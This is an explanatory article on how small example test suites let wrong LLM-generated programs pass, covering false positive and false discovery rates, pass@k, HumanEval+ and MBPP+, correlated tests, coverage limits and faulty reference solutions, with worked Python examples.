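# How weak example tests make code written by language models look more correct than it is

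## What example tests are and what passing them means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write computer programs from a description in ordinary English. People usually check such a program by running it on a few inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. An input paired with its correct output is an example test, and a collection of these tests is a test suite. Many programming systems that use language models also run their own drafts on a few tests, revise a draft if a test fails, and stop when every test passes. A program that passes has produced the correct output for those few inputs, but it may still be wrong on others.

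Researchers use tests to judge whether code is correct because the alternatives have worse problems. Comparing a program's text with a reference solution does not work well, since two programs that look different can do the same thing. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily in their scores on BLEU, a standard measure of textual similarity. A mathematical proof would show whether a program is correct for every input, but *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes such proofs as hard even in narrow domains, and harder still for arbitrary programming tasks.

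### One problem and its tests

HumanEval, a set of Python exercises that OpenAI released in 2021, contains a task named max_element. In the copy hosted on Hugging Face, the description is a one-line instruction to return the largest element of a list, followed by two examples. The list 1, 2, 3 should give 3, and the list 5, 3, −5, 2, −3, 3, 9, 0, 123, 1, −10 should give 123. These examples are the public tests, the few sample inputs and outputs that come with a problem and that the model or its surrounding system may use. The hidden tests decide the grade, and the system has no access to them while it works. This task has two hidden tests, which are the list 1, 2, 3 again and the longer list with 124 in place of 123.

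Now take this program, invented for illustration:

```python
def max_element(l):
    best = 0
    for x in l:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The function should return the largest number in a list. It stores the largest number so far, starting at 0. It passes all four tests, but on the list −3, −1, −2 it returns 0, which is not in the list. It fails in the same way on every list that contains only negative numbers.

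A program is correct when it returns the right output on every allowed input. For max_element, the allowed inputs are the infinitely many lists that have a largest element. It is fair to exclude the empty list, because it has no largest element, the task description does not mention it, and the solution that comes with the task crashes on it. Vague descriptions like this are common in HumanEval. Liu and colleagues wrote explicit conditions on the input, such as a requirement that a number be positive, for 83 of its 164 tasks.

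Software engineers have two standard measures of how thorough a test suite is. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. The two public tests execute every line of the program above and both outcomes of its comparison, so they have full coverage but still miss the fault. Mutation testing is more demanding. An engineer plants small faults in a correct program and counts how many the tests detect. The task's own solution starts from the first element of the list, and changing that starting value to 0 plants the fault above. None of the four tests detects it.

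### The oracle and the two kinds of mistake

Each test input needs a right output, and testers call the source of that output the oracle. The oracle can be a person who works out the answer by hand, or a reference solution, which is a program that the makers of the problem trust. A reference solution makes new tests easy to create, because testers can run it and the program being tested on any allowed input and compare the outputs.

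The method depends on the reference solution being correct. Liu and colleagues found faulty reference solutions for 18 of HumanEval's problems (11%). Ten had wrong logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty string, and three were too slow. One of the faulty solutions checks whether a date is valid, but it rejects 31 December 1999 because it is missing a pair of brackets. None of the dates in HumanEval's original tests exposes this error.

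A false positive is a wrong program that passes the tests, like the one above, and a false negative is a correct program that fails them. If someone had added 31 December 1999 as a test and taken the expected answer from the faulty reference, every correct date checker would have become a false negative. Problems with several right answers also produce false negatives if the grader compares outputs with a single stored answer. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about a quarter of the problems in CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems, accept more than one correct output for the same input.

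Contests also set a time limit. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) calls programs "slow positives" if they return the right outputs and pass the tests but are too inefficient for the problem's limits.

### Two rates that share a name

There are two ways to measure how often a test suite lets wrong programs through, and they can give very different results. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 20 are correct and 80 are wrong, and a test suite sorts them as follows.

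| | Pass the tests | Fail the tests | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 18 | 2 (false negatives) | 20 | True positive rate: 18/20 = 90% |
| Wrong programs | 12 (false positives) | 68 | 80 | **False positive rate: 12/80 = 15%** |
| All programs | 30 | 70 | 100 | **False discovery rate: 12/30 = 40%** |

The false positive rate, f, is the share of wrong programs that pass. It equals 1 minus the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong programs that the suite rejects (here 68/80, or 85%). The false discovery rate is the share of passing programs that are wrong. Both rates have the same numerator, the 12 wrong programs that pass, but different denominators.

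The false discovery rate depends heavily on which model wrote the programs. If the same suite tests 100 programs from a better model, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and its rates are unchanged, it accepts 72 of the correct ones and 3 of the wrong ones. The false positive rate is still 15%, but the false discovery rate falls from 40% to 4%. If p is the share of programs that are correct, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate, the false discovery rate is f(1 − p) / (tp + f(1 − p)). A low false discovery rate may therefore reflect a strong suite, a strong model or both.

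Papers use "false positive rate" for both quantities, and some call the second an "overfitting rate". Li and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 30% for HumanEval. They took 50 problems for which one of their smaller models had written programs that passed the tests, and read one passing program for each. They found that 30% of these passing programs were wrong, which is a false discovery rate. It does not imply that 30% of all wrong programs pass HumanEval's tests.

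### Scores and pass@k

A language model can write a different program each time it gets the same prompt, so a score has to fix how many attempts count. Pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the grading tests. One could draw k programs per problem and note whether any of them passes, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n of programs (200 in their experiments), count the number c that pass, and compute for each problem

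pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n, all come from the n − c failures. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

If 3 of 10 programs pass and k = 2, the 10 programs form 45 pairs, and in 21 of those pairs both programs fail. Pass@2 is therefore 1 − 21/45, or 53.3%. This formula, from Chen and colleagues, is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true chance that at least one of two programs passes. They show that computing 1 − 0.7² from the 30% pass rate, which gives 51%, is biased.

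The formula counts every program that passes, whether or not it is correct. If one of the 3 passing programs is a false positive, only 2 are correct, and the result drops to 1 − 28/45, or 37.8%. Counting that one wrong program out of ten as correct raises the result by more than 15 points.

When k is large, a user also has to find the program that passes. With Codex-S, a version of OpenAI's early coding model, at least one of 100 samples passed for 77.5% of HumanEval problems. When Chen and colleagues kept only the sample with the highest average log-probability for each problem, 44.5% passed. A user without the grading tests is closer to the second situation.

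### Five benchmarks

HumanEval consists of 164 hand-written problems. Each gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description, often with examples, and the model completes the function. Chen and colleagues count an average of 7.7 grading tests per problem. The prompt does not include the tests themselves, though some of them repeat its examples. The task named unique asks for the sorted distinct elements of a list, and its only grading test is the example in the prompt, so a function that returned that one answer for every input would pass. Test overfitting occurs when code is shaped in this way to the tests its writer could check and then fails on tests that were held back.

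*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) as 974 short Python tasks that an entry-level programmer could solve. Each task has three tests. *Dr. Boot* (2025) points out that these are part of the prompt, so the public tests are also the ones used for grading.

Li and colleagues built CodeContests mostly to train and test their own system, AlphaCode. For each problem, the model writes a whole program that reads input and prints output. The test set has 165 problems. On average, each problem statement includes 1.7 example tests, and the program is graded on 9.4 hidden tests from the contest site and another 192.7 that Li and colleagues generated.

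LiveCodeBench also draws on contests, but it keeps adding new problems and records their release dates, so evaluators can use only problems that cannot have been in a model's training data. The version Jain and colleagues describe has 612 problems from May 2023 to August 2024, with an average of more than 18 tests each. The model is given the examples in the problem statement and is graded on tests it does not see.

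SWE-bench uses existing software instead of exercises. Each task gives the model a project's code and an issue from GitHub, a code-hosting site. The issue is usually a bug report or feature request, and the model has to change the code to resolve it. The model can read and run the tests already in the project, but the tests that the developers added with their own fix are hidden and used to check the result. The number of tests varies with the project.

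HumanEval and MBPP are now dated measures of coding ability. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem in 2021, and Liu and colleagues measured 88.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. In *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, Silva and Perera (2026) report that current models score above 90% on both benchmarks, but warn that some of this may come from problems that leaked into training data. Both remain useful for studying tests because their problems are small enough for a person to check by hand.

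### Two errors, and two senses of overconfidence

Weak tests do harm in two places. The first is grading, where they inflate published scores: the benchmark counts a wrong program as a solution, and readers think the model is better than it is. The benchmark's makers can correct this later by keeping the original grading tests (the base tests), building a suite that is larger or better at catching errors (the extended tests), and grading the same programs again, as Liu and colleagues did with HumanEval+.

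Weak public tests can lead a system to accept wrong code. CodeSIM, one of the systems in Silva and Perera's experiments, runs its draft on the public tests and accepts it as final once they pass, so it does not fix errors that those tests miss. Better grading tests can reveal these errors in the score, but the system never sees those tests, so it cannot use them to fix its draft.

The two errors can occur separately. A system may stop too early because the public tests are poor, then fail strong hidden tests. In that case the score is accurate, even though the system accepted an incorrect program. The max_element program above would cause both errors, because the system would stop and the benchmark would count the problem as solved. Telling the errors apart on MBPP requires extra tests, because the same three tests are used both to decide when to stop and to score the program.

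Silva and Perera describe systems that stop too early as "overconfident". They measure this with the overconfidence gap, the share of problems on which the final program passes the public tests but fails the hidden ones. If a system's final programs pass the public tests on 70 of 100 problems, and 15 of those programs fail the hidden tests, the gap is 15%. The gap does not count wrong programs that also pass the hidden tests, so weak hidden tests make it look smaller than it is.

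A verifier is any check that accepts or rejects a candidate program, such as a test suite. Some systems ask the model to judge its own program, often by giving a probability that it is correct. Overconfidence then has its more usual statistical meaning, that the stated probabilities are too high. A model that gives 95% for each of 100 programs, when 70 of them are correct, is overconfident by 25 percentage points. CodeSIM's stopping rule doesn't use a stated probability, and a system may keep testing even when its model gives a probability of 95%.

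## Why a wrong program can pass a handful of examples

Task 58 in HumanEval requires a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote an answer that passes the base tests but is wrong, as Liu and colleagues discovered when they ran it on more inputs. In outline, the program is:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
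    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

A Python set is a collection with no repeats and no guaranteed order. The program sorts the shared elements correctly, but its last line turns the sorted list into a set and back into a list, which can undo the sorting. The first three rows below are base tests, and the fourth is an input that Liu and colleagues added.

| First list | Second list | Correct output | Program's output |
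|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The base tests come out in order because of how Python stores small sets. Raymond Hettinger, who wrote and maintains the code for Python's sets, explains this in its comments. Python keeps a set in a table of numbered slots. It computes a whole number (a hash) for each element, divides the hash by the size of the table, and tries the slot whose number is the remainder. To turn the set into a list, it reads the slots from first to last.

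The smallest table has eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, and the hash of a small positive whole number is the number itself. So 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4 and come out in order. The numbers 1 and 6 go into slots 1 and 6, but 8 goes into slot 0 because 8 divided by 8 leaves no remainder, so the three come out as 8, 1, 6.

These base tests nearly exposed the fault. In all three, the first list contains an 8 but the second does not, so the final set never includes 8. If the second list in the second test had been 3, 2, 8, the program would have returned 8, 2, 3 and failed.

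### The chance of passing by luck

Suppose a program gives the wrong output on a fraction θ of test inputs. If a tester draws n inputs independently, the program passes each one with probability 1 − θ and passes all of them with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs on which the program fails (θ) | 3 tests | 10 tests | 100 tests | 764 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
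| 0.001 | 99.7% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

The last column is the average number of tests per task in HumanEval+. For these tests, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write difficult inputs and then varied them automatically. If a fault affects one input in a thousand, even that many independent tests would miss it almost half the time. For a 95% chance of catching a fault, a tester needs about 3/θ tests, which is 30 when θ is 0.1 and 3,000 when θ is 0.001.

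θ depends on how the tester chooses the inputs as well as on the program. Suppose the two lists in task 58 share exactly three numbers. If the tester only uses numbers from 1 to 7, every number lands in its own slot, θ is 0, and no number of these tests will reveal the program's fault. If the tester picks the three shared numbers at random from 1 to 9, the program returns the wrong order for 44 of the 84 possible combinations, so θ is 52%.

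Random inputs rarely hit edge cases, because an edge case usually requires one exact value from a large range or several unlikely conditions at once. The faulty max_element program described earlier, which starts its search at 0, fails only when every number in the list is negative. If a tester generates lists of ten numbers, each as likely to be negative as positive, about one list in 1,024 will be all negative. θ is then about 0.001, and 764 random lists would miss the fault about 47% of the time. A tester who thinks to try an all-negative list, such as −3, −1, −2, finds the fault with one test, although that test reveals little about other faults.

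### Tests that resemble each other

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but they rarely are. In the three base tests above, the shared elements are all smaller than 8, so a hundred more tests of the same kind would not expose this fault.

Averages over many wrong programs can also mislead. Suppose half of the wrong programs fail on 20% of the inputs that a generator produces, and the other half fail on none of them. Half of the wrong programs will then pass any number of tests from that generator, even though the average failure rate θ is 0.1. If every wrong program had a θ of 0.1, almost none would pass 100 tests.

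Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, put this into a formula. They use the average correlation between tests, ρ, which is 0 if one test's success in catching a fault carries no information about another's, and 1 if the tests always succeed or fail together. Correlation makes the number of tests that catch a fault more variable. It multiplies the variance of that number by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and Ma and colleagues borrow their correction. They treat n correlated tests as a smaller number of independent ones:

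n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The chance of catching the fault is then about 1 − (1 − θ)^n_eff. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so the chance levels off at about 1 − (1 − θ)^(1/ρ). If θ and ρ are both 0.1, a suite of any size is equivalent to fewer than 10 independent tests. The chance of catching the fault is 62% with 100 tests and levels off at about 65% as more are added. If the tests were independent, 100 of them would catch the fault 99.997% of the time.

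Ma and colleagues describe this limit as an approximate upper bound, and detection can exceed it. Their correction matches the variance of the number of successful tests, but not necessarily the chance that this number is zero. Suppose half of the wrong programs fail on 5% of inputs and half on 15%. The average θ is again 0.1, ρ is about 0.028, and the formula gives a ceiling of 97.7%. Yet every one of these programs fails on at least 5% of inputs, so enough independent tests would catch practically all of them. The formula is more useful for explaining why detection levels off than for predicting where it will.

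One set of experiments used 1,840 recent problems from three programming-contest sites, with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions per problem. A language model generated random test inputs, and a reference solution supplied the correct outputs. On the problems from one of the sites, AtCoder, 100 such tests per problem rejected 82.85% of the wrong submissions, and each additional test added less to that figure than the one before. The tests rejected every known wrong submission for only 21.89% of the problems.

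A smaller set of better-chosen tests caught more wrong programs. Ma and colleagues built a system called SAGA, which gives a language model correct human solutions, along with failed submissions and their corrected versions, and has it look for inputs that separate right programs from wrong ones. With 50 tests per problem, SAGA rejected 93.81% of the wrong submissions, and it rejected all of them for 41.33% of the problems.

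Mixing tests from different models also helped. Averaged over suites of up to 50 tests, random tests from DeepSeek-V3 rejected every wrong submission for 20% of problems from Codeforces, another contest site. Tests from Qwen2.5-72B did so for 17%, and a mixture of the two did so for 26%. One would expect this if tests from the same model tend to miss the same faults.

Tests written by models also missed faults in human-written programs much more often than faults in model-written ones. Ma and colleagues found that the models' error patterns clustered tightly, while those of humans varied widely. Even in a benchmark that only grades models, a test suite suited to the mistakes of today's models may be less reliable for a later model that makes different ones.

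### How many tests a problem needs

A tester who already has a collection of wrong programs can work out how many tests it takes to reject them all. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* with a table that has one row per wrong program and one column per test. In their worked example, reproduced here with new labels, 1 means the program fails the test and 0 means it passes.

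| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rank of the table is the largest number of columns one can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Here the column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, and the rank is 3. Tests 1, 2 and 4 are enough to reject every program that the full suite rejects, because a program that passes tests 1 and 2 has zeros in both of their columns, so it also has a zero in column 3 and passes test 3.

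The rank is an upper limit on the number of tests needed. Tests 3 and 4 together are enough to reject all four programs, although they do not distinguish program A's error from program B's. The limit applies only to the wrong programs in the table. A new program might fail only on an input that none of the tests contains.

Luo and colleagues used this idea to build TC-Bench, a benchmark for methods that generate tests. They started with submissions to programming contests and the contests' own tests. For each problem, they selected as many wrong programs as the rank of its table, with failures that overlapped as little as possible. TC-Bench has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs, or about 10.7 per problem.

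One of their examples is finding the largest and smallest numbers in a window that slides along a list of up to a million numbers. They reduced 96 wrong programs to 8. One of the eight reserves space for only 100,000 input numbers, so a handful of short examples would never expose it. Another reads off the answer for each window before including the newest number, and it fails eight of the ten contest tests. The rank is 8, but four well-chosen tests out of the ten reject all eight programs.

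Luo and colleagues tried five methods of generating tests with 13 language models, and the best combination rejected 62.96% of the wrong programs. In that combination, Claude 4, a model from 2025, wrote programs to produce the test inputs, and a correct solution supplied the expected outputs. Methods without access to a correct solution rejected at most 36%.

When Luo and colleagues varied the number of generated tests from one to five times the rank, most of the gain came from the first doubling, and gains generally leveled off after three times the rank. The rank guarantees that a small sufficient suite exists among the contest's tests, but a generator doesn't have those tests to choose from.

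The 62.96% figure applies to TC-Bench, a deliberately difficult collection from which Luo and colleagues had removed programs that failed more than 80% of the contest tests, along with many that repeated the same errors. To measure the effect of this selection, they took 100 problems and had Claude 4 generate tests with LiveCodeBench's method. The tests rejected nearly 100% of all the wrong programs submitted for these problems, but just over 50% of those in TC-Bench. A test suite's false positive rate therefore depends on which wrong programs it is run on.

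### Why executing a line does not show that it is right

Code coverage can be measured without a collection of wrong programs, but full coverage does not guarantee that a suite will catch a fault. Tests with full coverage missed the fault in max_element. They also miss the one in task 58, where the faulty last line runs in every base test and happens to return the right answer. A test exposes a faulty line only if it runs the line on values that make it go wrong and the error reaches the output. Coverage also cannot reveal a missing case, because there is no line to execute.

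Mutation testing does check outputs, but the planted faults may not resemble real ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of a rule that changes < to ≤. A rule like that would not produce the unnecessary conversion to a set in task 58.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) tested these measures on faults in model-written code. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write 233,300 programs for four Python benchmarks. Some of the task descriptions were deliberately defective, to produce a wider range of mistakes. The researchers compared the programs with reference solutions and found 73,785 faulty ones. They excluded those that failed more than a quarter of the available tests, then kept only the fault that was hardest to detect for each task and model, which left 6,066 faults.

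A model also wrote a large pool of tests. For each fault, Hamidi and colleagues picked tests from the pool at random and kept each one only if it raised the measure under study, until the kept tests scored as high as the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times for each measure.

They then counted two outcomes. A suite triggers a fault if the faulty program and the correct one give different outputs on at least one test. It detects the fault if the faulty program's output on such a test also differs from the expected output written into it.

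| Measure used to select the tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage (lines executed) | 32.9% | about 1–2% |
| Branch coverage (outcomes of each decision) | 38.9% | about 1–2% |
| Mutation score (planted faults caught) | 32.2% | about 1–2% |

In their abstract, Hamidi and colleagues give mutation testing a marginal lead, but on these averages the suites selected by branch coverage trigger the most faults. The order varies by benchmark, and the differences are mostly small. Among suites with the same number of tests, selecting by any of the three measures was little better than selecting at random.

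Detection was so low because the expected outputs were often wrong. Earlier work had found that a model shown a faulty program tends to write tests that expect the program's faulty output. A benchmark with a correct reference solution avoids this problem, so the triggering figures are the relevant ones for grading. Suites with as much branch coverage as the whole pool still failed to trigger 61% of the faults.

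These cases were deliberately hard, and most faults are easier to find. Across all 73,785 faulty programs, the median fault affected about 34% of the tests. If θ is 0.34, a program passes ten independent tests only 1.6% of the time. A small suite therefore removes many wrong programs, and those that still pass and distort a score disproportionately have a small θ.

### What surviving programs do to a score

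Suppose that a share p of a model's programs is correct, that the grading tests accept all of these, and that the tests have a false positive rate of f. The wrong programs make up a share 1 − p, and a fraction f of them pass. This gives

apparent score = p + (1 − p)f

share of passing programs that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If 40% of a model's programs are correct (p = 0.4) and 30% of its wrong programs pass the examples (f = 0.3), its apparent score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, or 58%. Of the programs that pass, 0.4/0.58, or 69%, are correct and 31% are wrong.

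The inflation is (1 − p)f, so for a given f it is larger for weaker models, which narrows the gaps between models. With f = 0.3, true scores of 40% and 60% appear as 58% and 72%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 14. If f were the same for every model, the ranking would still be correct, and anyone who knew f could recover the true score from the apparent score s as (s − f)/(1 − f).

In practice f varies from model to model. Liu and colleagues graded one program per task from each model, first with HumanEval's base tests and then with the extended tests of HumanEval+. If we treat the programs that pass the extended tests as correct, we can estimate f from these scores.

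| Model | Pass base tests | Pass extended tests | Wrong programs that passed base tests | Estimated f | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B | 54 of 164 | 44 of 164 | 10 of 120 | 8% | 81% |
| ChatGPT | 120 of 164 | 104 of 164 | 16 of 60 | 27% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 145 of 164 | 125 of 164 | 20 of 39 | 51% | 86% |

The same base tests let through 8% of the wrong programs from the weakest of these models and 51% of those from the strongest. These estimates rest on small counts and would be higher if the extended tests also missed some faults. The rate is probably higher for the strongest model because its remaining mistakes are mostly subtle, while a weak model makes many mistakes that almost any test exposes. If the base tests had let through only 8% of GPT-4's wrong programs, about 97% of its passing programs would have been correct. The actual figure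 was 86%, close to ChatGPT's, so a passing result from a stronger model is not necessarily more trustworthy.

Differences in f can also reverse a ranking. If one model has a true score of 50% and an f of 0.3, and another has a true score of 52% and an f of 0.2, the first appears to score 65% and the second about 62%. Ma and colleagues saw such a reversal when they replaced LiveCodeBench's tests with SAGA's on 101 AtCoder problems. The average score fell by 9.56% in relative terms, and Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B swapped places.

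They also submitted model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, a site that checks solutions with its own tests. There, 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard problems failed. These are false discovery rates, which correspond to the second formula, and they suggest that passing the tests is weaker evidence of correctness on harder problems.

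The second formula also applies to public tests, where weak tests can lead the system that writes the code to accept a wrong draft. Suppose a system accepts the first draft that passes its public tests, and for a given problem p is 0.4 and f is 0.3. The accepted draft is then wrong 31% of the time, and allowing more independent attempts does not change that figure. Public suites are usually smaller than grading suites, so their f is likely to be higher. At f = 0.6, 47% of the accepted drafts would be wrong.

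## Adding tests to HumanEval and MBPP

In 2023, Liu and colleagues became the first to measure systematically how many wrong programs pass HumanEval's tests. Earlier evidence came from small hand checks, such as the one behind the 30% figure in the AlphaCode paper. Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to an existing benchmark, and used it to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+. They graded 26 models with both the original and the extended tests. Those models are now far behind the best, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but developers still report results on HumanEval+.

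### How EvalPlus makes tests

EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT for test inputs. For each task, the prompt contains the reference solution, some of the existing test inputs and an instruction to generate difficult or unusual new ones. Three such prompts give about 30 seed inputs per task. A language model suits this step because it can meet conditions that random generation rarely meets, such as requiring the input to be a palindrome. However, it is too slow and expensive to write a thousand inputs for every task.

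EvalPlus produces the rest by making small changes to the inputs it already has. Liu and colleagues call this type-aware mutation, because the change depends on the type of data. (Mutation testing changes the program instead.) EvalPlus adds or subtracts 1 from a number. In a list, it removes, repeats, inserts or alters an item, so 6, 8, 1 might become 6, 8, 8, 1 or 6, 9, 1. It adds each new input to the pool and may change it again later. Running this for an hour on each task gave roughly 1,000 more inputs per task.

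Some changes produce inputs that the task does not allow. If a function expects a positive number, repeated subtraction eventually gives zero and negative numbers, and it would be unfair to fail a program for what it does with them. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote input conditions for 83 tasks as code, such as `assert n > 0`. They call these conditions contracts, and EvalPlus discards every input that breaks one.

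EvalPlus then runs the model's program and a reference solution on the remaining inputs and compares the outputs, with a small tolerance for decimal numbers. A program also fails a test if it takes more than four times as long as the reference solution, although the time limit is never below 200 milliseconds. Some of the additional failures may therefore be slow programs with correct outputs. Later versions allow more time, and the default minimum is now one second.

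The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1. The original average is higher than the 7.7 that Chen and colleagues counted because four very simple tasks, such as adding two numbers, have about 100 random test inputs each. Without those inputs, the average is 7.3. The extended suites range from 12 to 1,100 tests.

### How far the scores fell

For the scores below, the model wrote one program per task, choosing the most likely next piece of text at every step.

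| Model | Base tests | Extended tests | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 12.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 9.8 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 8.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 4.2 |
| CodeGen-16B | 32.9% | 26.8% | 6.1 |

The abstract gives a larger figure, a relative fall of up to 28.9% in pass@100. In percentage points, GPT-4's loss of 12.2 was the largest among the 26 models when each wrote one program per task in this way.

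Manual review supports the finding that HumanEval's tests miss real faults. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) examined programs by six models and found 19 that had passed HumanEval's tests but were wrong. One, by GPT-3.5, fails when its input is 0. The extended tests caught 16 such programs from ChatGPT and 20 from GPT-4, so running more tests probably finds more faults than reading the code.

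Liu and colleagues also argue that weak tests can produce the wrong ranking of models. On the base tests, ChatGPT tied with one open model, WizardCoder-CodeLlama, and beat another, Phind-CodeLlama. On the extended tests, it scored below both.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. On the extended tests, WizardCoder-CodeLlama leads ChatGPT by 2 tasks out of 164, and Phind-CodeLlama leads it by 6. Eval-Arena, a project that compares thousands of pairs of models, found that the smallest statistically significant difference on HumanEval+ was 6.7 points, or 11 tasks. The order also changed when Liu and colleagues sampled programs at random. Phind-CodeLlama was then already ahead of ChatGPT on the base tests (71.6% to 69.4%), and WizardCoder-CodeLlama was behind ChatGPT on both suites.

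The fall in each model's score is more reliable, because the two suites graded the same programs. Extra tests make each grade stricter, but a comparison between models still uses only 164 tasks. Eval-Arena also estimated how clearly each benchmark shows the benefit of doubling a model's size, relative to random variation. The ratio was 1.12 for HumanEval and 0.50 for HumanEval+.

### A few well-chosen tests

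Liu and colleagues also built a smaller suite, HumanEval+ Mini, which keeps only the most useful of the new tests. They selected these tests with greedy set cover. To reject a collection of known wrong programs, for example, this method picks the test that rejects the most of them, then the test that rejects the most of those left, and continues until no remaining test rejects any more.

They selected tests to match the full suite in three ways, first separately and then together: executing the same branches, detecting the same planted faults, and rejecting the same wrong programs written by other models. When they graded a model, they did not use its own wrong programs to select the tests. In the table below, every suite includes the base tests, and a program counts as caught if it passed the base tests and failed the larger suite.

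| Suite | Tests per task | GPT-4's score | GPT-4 programs caught | ChatGPT programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base tests | 9.6 | 88.4% | – | – |
| Chosen for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 | 3 |
| Chosen for planted faults | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 | 6 |
| Chosen for other models' wrong programs | about 14 | 78.7% | 16 | 13 |
| Chosen for all three (Mini) | about 16 | 78.0% | 17 | 13 |
| All extended tests | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 | 16 |

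Mini adds six or seven well-chosen tests to each task, and it caught 17 of the 20 GPT-4 programs that the full suite caught. The suite chosen for planted faults caught about twice as many wrong programs as the suite chosen for coverage, though the two are almost the same size. Coverage was a poor way to choose tests here too, probably because the base tests already execute most branches, so few new tests would increase it.

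Mini was least effective on the strongest models. It missed three programs from GPT-4 and three from ChatGPT that the full suite caught, but at most one from each of the other 17 models in this experiment. Mini also saves little time. EvalPlus estimates that it runs about 23% faster than the full suite, which needs only a few seconds to grade one program per task.

### Faulty reference solutions

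With hundreds of new inputs per task, a mistake in a reference solution could produce hundreds of wrong expected outputs. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote HumanEval's reference solutions and found the 18 faulty originals by comparing the old versions with the new ones.

The date checker that rejects 31 December 1999 contains this condition for rejecting a date:

```python
month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30
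```

The programmer wanted to reject dates in April, June, September and November if the day is below 1 or above 30. But Python groups `and` before `or`, much as arithmetic does multiplication before addition, so it evaluates the condition as "(the month is one of these four and the day is below 1) or the day is above 30". The program therefore rejects the 31st of every month, including valid dates such as 31 December. Putting brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` fixes the fault.

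Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, found that 21 of the 164 original solutions failed the HumanEval+ tests. They attributed 16 of the failures to boundary values, slow code or unusual inputs. They set the other five aside because the task descriptions were too ambiguous to determine the right output.

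They then had Claude 4 Sonnet write new example tests and property-based tests for the 16 faulty solutions. A property-based test states a rule that every output must obey and checks it on many generated inputs. Each kind found 11 of the faults, and together they found 13, including the one in the date checker. Neither kind found the other three, which HumanEval+ exposes.

The rewritten benchmark also had errors. The EvalPlus change log lists corrections to the contracts, inputs or reference solutions of at least 18 HumanEval tasks, and task 32 needed corrections in three releases. Scores from different versions may therefore differ slightly. In an example in the documentation, GPT-4 scores 76.8% on the extended tests, which is one more task solved than in the original paper.

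### What MBPP+ adds

MBPP needed repairs as well as more tests. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) explains that several problems in the original benchmarks had wrong tests or ambiguous descriptions, which penalized models for reasonable interpretations. According to the notes on the EvalPlus leaderboard, EvalPlus began with 427 MBPP tasks that people had already cleaned up, and kept 399. In April 2024 it removed another 21 with broken tests, which left 378.

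EvalPlus told users to expect scores about 4 points higher on both the base and extended tests after this last revision, which also improved the oracle. False negatives had therefore been lowering MBPP scores appreciably while weak tests were raising them.

The extended MBPP suite adds an average of 104 tests per task, according to *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The three original tests for each task are public, so the added tests are MBPP's first hidden ones.

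### When the description is vague

A program can fail a test because the task description doesn't explain how to handle the input, and it is then debatable whether the model made a mistake. Contracts solve part of this problem by excluding inputs that the task does not allow. But if the description can reasonably be read two ways for an allowed input, the reference solution follows one reading, and a program that follows the other fails.

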